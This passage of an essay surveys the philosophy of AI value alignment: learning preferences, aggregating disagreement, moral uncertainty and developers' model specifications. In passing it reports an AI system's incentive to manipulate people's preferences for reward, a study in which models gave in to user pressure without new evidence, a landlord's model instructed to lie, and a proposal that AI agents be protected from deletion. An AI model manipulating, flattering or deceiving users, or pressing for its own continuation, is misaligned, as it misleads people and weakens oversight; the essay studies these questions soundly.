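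Another reply is to learn people's biases from cases where we already know what they want. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game. With that and some further assumptions, the researchers could infer what servers believe about their chances when they aim in different directions. Comparing those beliefs with actual results could show where servers go wrong. A system might then expect people to make similar mistakes elsewhere, but it would have to assume that biases carry over from one activity to another. Many of the choices that matter most also lack a clear measure of success.

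Some biases also cannot be detected from people's choices alone. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *From Observation to Intervention* for people who misperceive outcomes at a fixed rate. Suppose 80% of a café's coffees are good, but one customer recognises only three-quarters of the good ones, so 60% seem good to her. She will behave exactly like an unbiased customer of a café where 60% really are good, so an observer who sees only their choices can never tell the two customers apart.

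People with confirmation bias discount bad results more heavily the more confident they already are. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect this bias by making someone's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person will give up on it, while a biased person who was confident enough to begin with will probably carry on. It is an open question whether anyone could detect the bias without interfering. The test also distinguishes only between two kinds of learner that the researchers have specified, so a customer who kept returning to a bad café because she liked the owner would look biased.

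A more cautious reply is to accept partial identification, where the evidence narrows down the possible rewards without singling one out. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping every reward that fits the evidence and choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. Suppose a robot knows that tea is worth between £1 and £5 more to Clara than coffee, and that fetching tea would cost her an extra £2. If it fetches tea, she loses at most £1. If it brings coffee, she could miss out on £3. So it should fetch the tea, and its designers know that its uncertainty about her preference could cost her up to £1. If that were too much, they would have to collect more evidence or settle for a weaker guarantee.

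This is the most honest of the three replies, but it also needs assumptions about how Clara chooses. Without them, every reward fits her choices, and the robot is back to choosing at random. With them, a system can learn a great deal, as Google Maps did. The assumptions are fairly uncontroversial when the question is which route a driver likes, but harder to agree on when the question is whether a gambler's bets are mistakes or what he really wants.

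### From preferences to values

Suppose the system has solved this problem and knows exactly what everyone prefers. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews the objections to treating those preferences as values. Some preferences rest on mistakes. For example, Clara may love a teapot without knowing that its glaze is leaching lead into her tea. A system could allow for this by working out what she would want if she were better informed, which is still largely a factual question.

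Preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances are harder to deal with, a problem Li traces to the economist Amartya Sen. A woman whose family never let her go to school may sincerely say that she doesn't want an education. The system's designers make a moral judgement whether the system overrides her preference because her upbringing was unjust or simply does what she wants.

Li also reports a proposal by Edelman and colleagues that systems learn "thick" values, which include the reasons that justify them. Without those reasons, a system could adopt preferences that come from manipulation or addiction. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system might have an incentive to manipulate people itself, since it could earn more reward by giving them preferences that were easier to satisfy.

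Knowing people's reasons would help when those reasons are factual, such as a belief that executions deter murder. But if someone said that murderers deserve to die, the system would understand that person better without learning whether the claim was right. A system that perfectly learned the preferences of most free people before 1700 would have learned to accept slavery.

It is reasonable to reply that an AI system shouldn't judge people's preferences at all, because people have a right to run their own lives, but that is a moral view. If a survey found that everyone held it, the system would learn one more preference, but not whether the view is correct.

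### Whose preferences?

People also want incompatible things, so even a system that could read each person's preferences without error would still have to decide what to do when they clashed. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, takes Armstrong and Mindermann's result to show that a system needs normative assumptions to resolve such conflicts, but their theorem is about one person at a time.

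Shared preferences don't always determine what a system should do. In one of Worley's examples, Alice and Bob both want to be treated fairly. When she asks for pie and he asks for cake, a system could satisfy that preference by giving both what they want or by giving neither anything.

The same problem arises when developers train a language model on the judgements of many raters. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's moral choices with those of language models. People and models chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, for 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. Overall, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority's choice. For eight language models from 2024 and 2025, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. The participants were choosing between patients, not rating a model's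 answers, so the results don't measure how often raters disagree, but they do show how much disagreement a model can hide if it nearly always gives the same answer.

Training on comparisons can hide disagreement too. In a common model of such data, which Lazzati and Metelli include among theirs, each option has a score, and people usually but not always pick the option with the higher score. If 83% of people choose patient A and 17% choose patient B, A's score is higher by ln(83/17), or about 1.6. The score difference would be the same whether everyone was unsure and leaned towards A, or 83 in every 100 were certain about A and the other 17 were certain about B.

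Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking each person the same question several times. Suppose they found that 17% of people firmly believed B should get the kidney. Dickerson and colleagues think an aligned model should represent that disagreement faithfully, but the hospital has only one kidney. It could follow the majority every time or hold a lottery that gave B a 17% chance, and the survey would be equally accurate either way.

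## What can be done when evidence leaves a value question open?

The hospital has to give the kidney to someone even if people disagree about the rule for choosing, and developers of AI systems also have to act before people agree. Suppose Nora has no lamb of her own in winter and asks her AI shopping assistant to order some. Its developer needs a policy for such requests, although nobody has settled whether Sam is right about eating animals. The developer could look for a fair way to choose a policy instead of trying to find the right answer.

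### Three fair procedures

Gabriel recommends this approach. He doubts that any existing moral theory captures the whole truth, and thinks that even someone who found the true theory probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building it into powerful technology would then mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. He therefore asks which principles for AI people could accept as free and equal while keeping their own moral views, and he considers three ways of finding them:

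- **Overlapping consensus:** look for principles that people already share, even if their reasons differ. One person may support human rights because life is sacred, and another because rights promote welfare.
- **The veil of ignorance:** ask, as Rawls did, what people would choose if they didn't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and might want it to benefit the worst-off people most.
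- **Social choice:** combine people's actual views, by calculation or by voting.

None of these clearly settles whether the assistant should order the lamb. Human rights don't cover sheep. People behind the veil would probably forbid killing lambs if they thought they might turn out to be lambs, but much of Nora and Sam's disagreement is about whether lambs count. Most voters would probably let the assistant order meat, but sheep have no vote, and Gabriel himself says social choice seems unable to settle whose interests count.

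He also warns that people can agree on words without agreeing on what they mean. He cites a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they were converging on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but that interpretations of those principles differed substantially.

### A vote in place of a proof

If the developer could prove that eating lamb is wrong, it could show Nora the proof when the assistant refused her order. It can't do this while reasonable people disagree about what is right, and even about whether there is a right answer. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, call this lack of justification a justificatory gap. Democratic approaches try to fill it with the political justification that everyone the rules affect had a say in making them.

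One defence of these approaches is that voting tends to produce the right answer. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right if each voter judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. With 101 voters, the majority will be right about 98% of the time if each voter has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. A vote on slavery before 1700 would probably have gone wrong in this way. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. Steingrüber and Baum point out that it could be used to defend a panel of experts too.

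The other defence is that a vote prevents illegitimate coercion. If the assistant refuses to order lamb because its developer disapproves of meat, Nora seems to be living by somebody else's values. Steingrüber and Baum reply that she isn't coerced if she can easily buy lamb elsewhere, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. She would be coerced if everyone had to shop through that one assistant. Governments could therefore prevent much of this coercion by ensuring that people can choose between differently aligned systems.

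This is a good answer for Nora, but it doesn't help the tenant with asthma. The landlord chooses the model that answers her emails, so a wider choice of models would only make it easier for him to find one that will lie. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts alone may not be enough, and that voters alone may not be either. They suggest combining the two, with safeguards against monopolies, but leave open how to do it.

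### Who chooses the procedure?

People also disagree about which procedure is fair. For example, a global vote on principles for AI could give one vote to each person or one to each country. Choosing between procedures can be as hard as choosing between values, even with only three voters. Suppose Asha, Ben and Carla have to decide whether shopping assistants should order meat, order it with a warning, or refuse:

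| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asha** | Order | Warn | Refuse |
| **Ben** | Warn | Refuse | Order |
| **Carla** | Refuse | Order | Warn |

A majority prefers ordering to warning, a majority prefers warning to refusing, and a majority prefers refusing to ordering. If the three vote on two policies and then put the winner against the third, the result depends on which two they start with. Starting with "order" against "warn" leads to "refuse", Carla's favourite. Starting with "warn" against "refuse" leads to "order", Asha's favourite, and starting with "refuse" against "order" leads to "warn", Ben's favourite. They could vote on where to start, but if each of them thinks ahead, they will disagree about that in the same way.

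Gabriel mentions this danger of a regress and answers briefly that people can publicly discuss rival proposals and support those that stand up best to scrutiny. He also agrees with Amartya Sen that no system for combining people's values will ever be perfect. Steingrüber and Baum press the objection further. They argue that any democratic procedure relies on moral assumptions, such as that votes should count equally, and that some people may reasonably reject them. If nothing justifies the procedure, it can't justify its results. They say this doesn't refute democratic approaches, but they leave defenders of those approaches to answer it.

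The regress matters less in practice when people happen to agree on a procedure. Ruth and Daniel might both accept that an elected parliament should decide whether to keep the death penalty. The aristocrat, who thinks only a few superior people matter, would reject equal votes, and nothing in the procedure itself could persuade him. Even a procedure everyone accepts settles only what the state will do. If Daniel loses the vote, he has a reason to obey the law, but no reason to think he was wrong unless the voters were likely to be right. Gabriel also wants any procedure to allow for widespread moral error, since past societies accepted serious injustices.

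### Acting on 80% confidence

Nora could instead decide for herself while admitting that she might be wrong. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". Under this rule, she would score each option according to each moral view she finds plausible, multiply each score by her confidence in that view, and choose the option with the highest total.

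Suppose Nora is 80% confident that eating lamb is fine, in which case the pleasure makes it worth +1. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it is gravely wrong, which she scores at −10. Eating lentils scores 0 either way. The expected value of eating lamb is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2.

So she should eat the lentils, even though she thinks Sam is probably mistaken. With these scores, she should eat lamb only if she is more than 10/11 (about 91%) confident that it is fine. A regulator who withholds a drug that is probably safe uses the same reasoning.

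The rule can produce agreement about what to do without agreement about morality, since Nora and Sam would now both eat lentils. But a neighbour who is 95% confident that lamb is fine would get 0.95 − 0.5 = +0.45, and under the rule should eat it. Gabriel similarly objects that anyone who used such a method for AI would still have to justify the conclusion to people with different levels of confidence in each view.

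Another objection is that different moral theories may share no common scale. Nora's view might measure acts by the pleasure they produce. On Sam's view, killing a lamb might be much worse than stealing a bicycle and much less bad than murder. Neither view determines how much pleasure is as important as one dead lamb. Dividing every score in Sam's view by ten preserves the order of all acts and the proportions between them, but eating lamb now scores −1 instead of −10. Its expected value becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so Nora should eat it. We can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because both scales measure temperature, but it isn't clear that the two moral views measure the same thing.

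Some defenders of the rule reply that we should rescale the theories so their scores are equally spread out, which would give the theories equal weight except for differences in their probability. But the result depends on which acts we include. If we include only the two meals, lamb and lentils are equally far apart on both views, so Nora follows the view she thinks more probable. If we include every act open to her, Sam's view may count for more, because it ranks eating lamb among the worst things she is likely to do. She could avoid comparing theories by always acting on the most probable one, but then she would eat the lamb even if she were only 51% confident that it was fine.

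Steingrüber and Baum think a rule like this might let developers justify an AI system's values without a vote. But they add that the justification would be only as strong as the case for the rule, so people who disagreed about the rule would face much the same regress as people who disagreed about voting.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

An assistant could also tell Nora about Sam's argument and let her decide. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, worry that models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. A model that told Nora eating lamb was fine and told Sam it was wrong would express both views overall, but neither neighbour would hear the other side.

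Researchers tested two models that newer ones have since replaced, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 short conversations and GPT-4o on 100. In each conversation, a user asked for advice while making a debatable claim, then insisted on the claim or complained about the answer without giving new evidence. In one illustration, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The model warns against it, the user calls the model too cautious, and the model then endorses the plan.

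| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view after pressure | 73% | 81% |
| Revisions that gave in to pressure | 49% | 62% |
| Revisions based on a new reason | 18% | 11% |

The remaining revisions were mixed. Coders counted ambiguous revisions as giving in, which may overstate how often the models gave in. The users also offered no new reasons, so a revision could be well founded only if the model came up with a reason itself. Both models did best on claims whose facts could be checked, and worst on personal and professional questions about values, where they had no outside evidence to rely on.

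Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to acknowledge the limits of a view, point out conflicts between values, and change position only for good reasons. But people disagree about what counts as a good reason. A coder who accepts only published research would reject a revision that appeals to a farmer's experience, while another coder might accept it. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest reporting a range of judgements, stating whose standards the coders used, or choosing coders who reflect the model's users, but they don't say which is best.

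### Terms that rivals could accept

People with different values can sometimes agree on terms because each side gains from them. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes such a contract between humans and future AI agents. Sekatskaya thinks that if moral truths are objective, an AI might discover them the way it might prove a theorem, and so come to share whatever correct values people have. But she wants the contract to hold even if this never happens. AI agents would get legal protection against deletion and own the computing resources they need to exist. In return, they would obey the law and contribute to science and the economy.

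A contract like this replaces part of a value question with the factual question of whether each side would do better by keeping the terms than by breaking them. Sekatskaya predicts that AI agents would keep them, because war is risky and other AI agents would have an interest in stopping one that tried to seize power. If she is wrong, the contract may last only until one side no longer needs the other. The aristocrat's self-interest gave the weak so little protection for the same reason.

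Sekatskaya's contract isn't meant for people with rival moral views, but Nora and Sam could try something similar. They might agree that assistants should order meat only from farms where animals live well. Both might prefer this to more arguing, but the lamb has nothing to offer in return for its life. Sekatskaya leaves public debate to settle her contract's exact terms and which AI systems it would protect. The people in that debate would also have to agree on a procedure.

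### Handing the choice to a person

Ruth Chang proposes that AI systems leave some choices to people. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that designers should build machines to recognise hard choices, meaning those between options that are on a par. She thinks a machine may toss a coin when it is merely uncertain which option is better, but that the options in a hard choice never justify a coin toss. According to Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she thinks people should resolve hard choices by committing to an option.

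*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, uses recruitment as its main example. It describes a system that would flag a hard choice between two job candidates and ask the hiring committee which values matter most. The committee's answer would also affect how the system treated later candidates. The project was planned to last a year and use only simplified models.

In a column for the New Statesman (2021), Chang objected that AI systems treat values as quantities like length or weight. If she is right, Nora's scores are doubtful even within a single moral view. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that agents that work by optimising several objectives can't recognise when those objectives are incommensurable, and so can't tell when to ask for help. Chang's project tries to solve this by changing how the systems compare options. Wang also thinks that asking a person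 isn't enough in many situations. A self-driving car about to crash, for instance, can't wait for its passenger to choose.

The proposal suits Maya, who is choosing her own career and can't decide. It is less helpful when people disagree, because somebody has to choose whom the machine should ask. Nora and Sam disagree about the lamb, so whichever of them the assistant asks will get their way. The landlord's model would learn little by asking the landlord whether honesty matters more than letting the flat, because he has already told it to lie.

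### What developers tell their models

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that it wants its models to be good and wise in practice, including when people are uncertain or disagree about morality. It hopes that Claude, like people, can act ethically without first resolving difficult philosophical questions, a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

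According to the blogger rickmossart, in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares ethics to "open empirical questions in physics or unresolved problems in mathematics". The constitution also suggests that Claude try to have "calibrated uncertainty" about ethics, meaning confidence that matches how likely each view is to be right.

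The comparison is useful as advice to keep an open mind and follow the arguments. But calibration is much easier to check in empirical matters than in moral ones, because the difficulty McGrath describes in testing a person's moral judgement also applies to Claude's.

Lawfare argues that the constitution's emphasis on privacy, autonomy and individual well-being is distinctively Western. Treating ethics as an open inquiry doesn't remove this problem, because an inquiry has to start from somebody's values.

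OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how the company's models behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of an earlier version, which include assuming an objective point of view and being willing to present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, that guidance also tells models not to steer users by leaving out important perspectives. A model discussing taxes, for example, should give arguments on both sides. These rules concern how a model should present a disagreement, and they don't liken moral questions to open empirical ones.

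If Nora's assistant followed them, it would probably give her Sam's argument as well as her own. This seems fair for eating meat, but it would be strange to present slavery as a question with two reasonable sides. Developers therefore have to decide which moral questions are open, and they can't do so just by checking whether people currently disagree, because hardly anyone in 1600 would have called slavery controversial.
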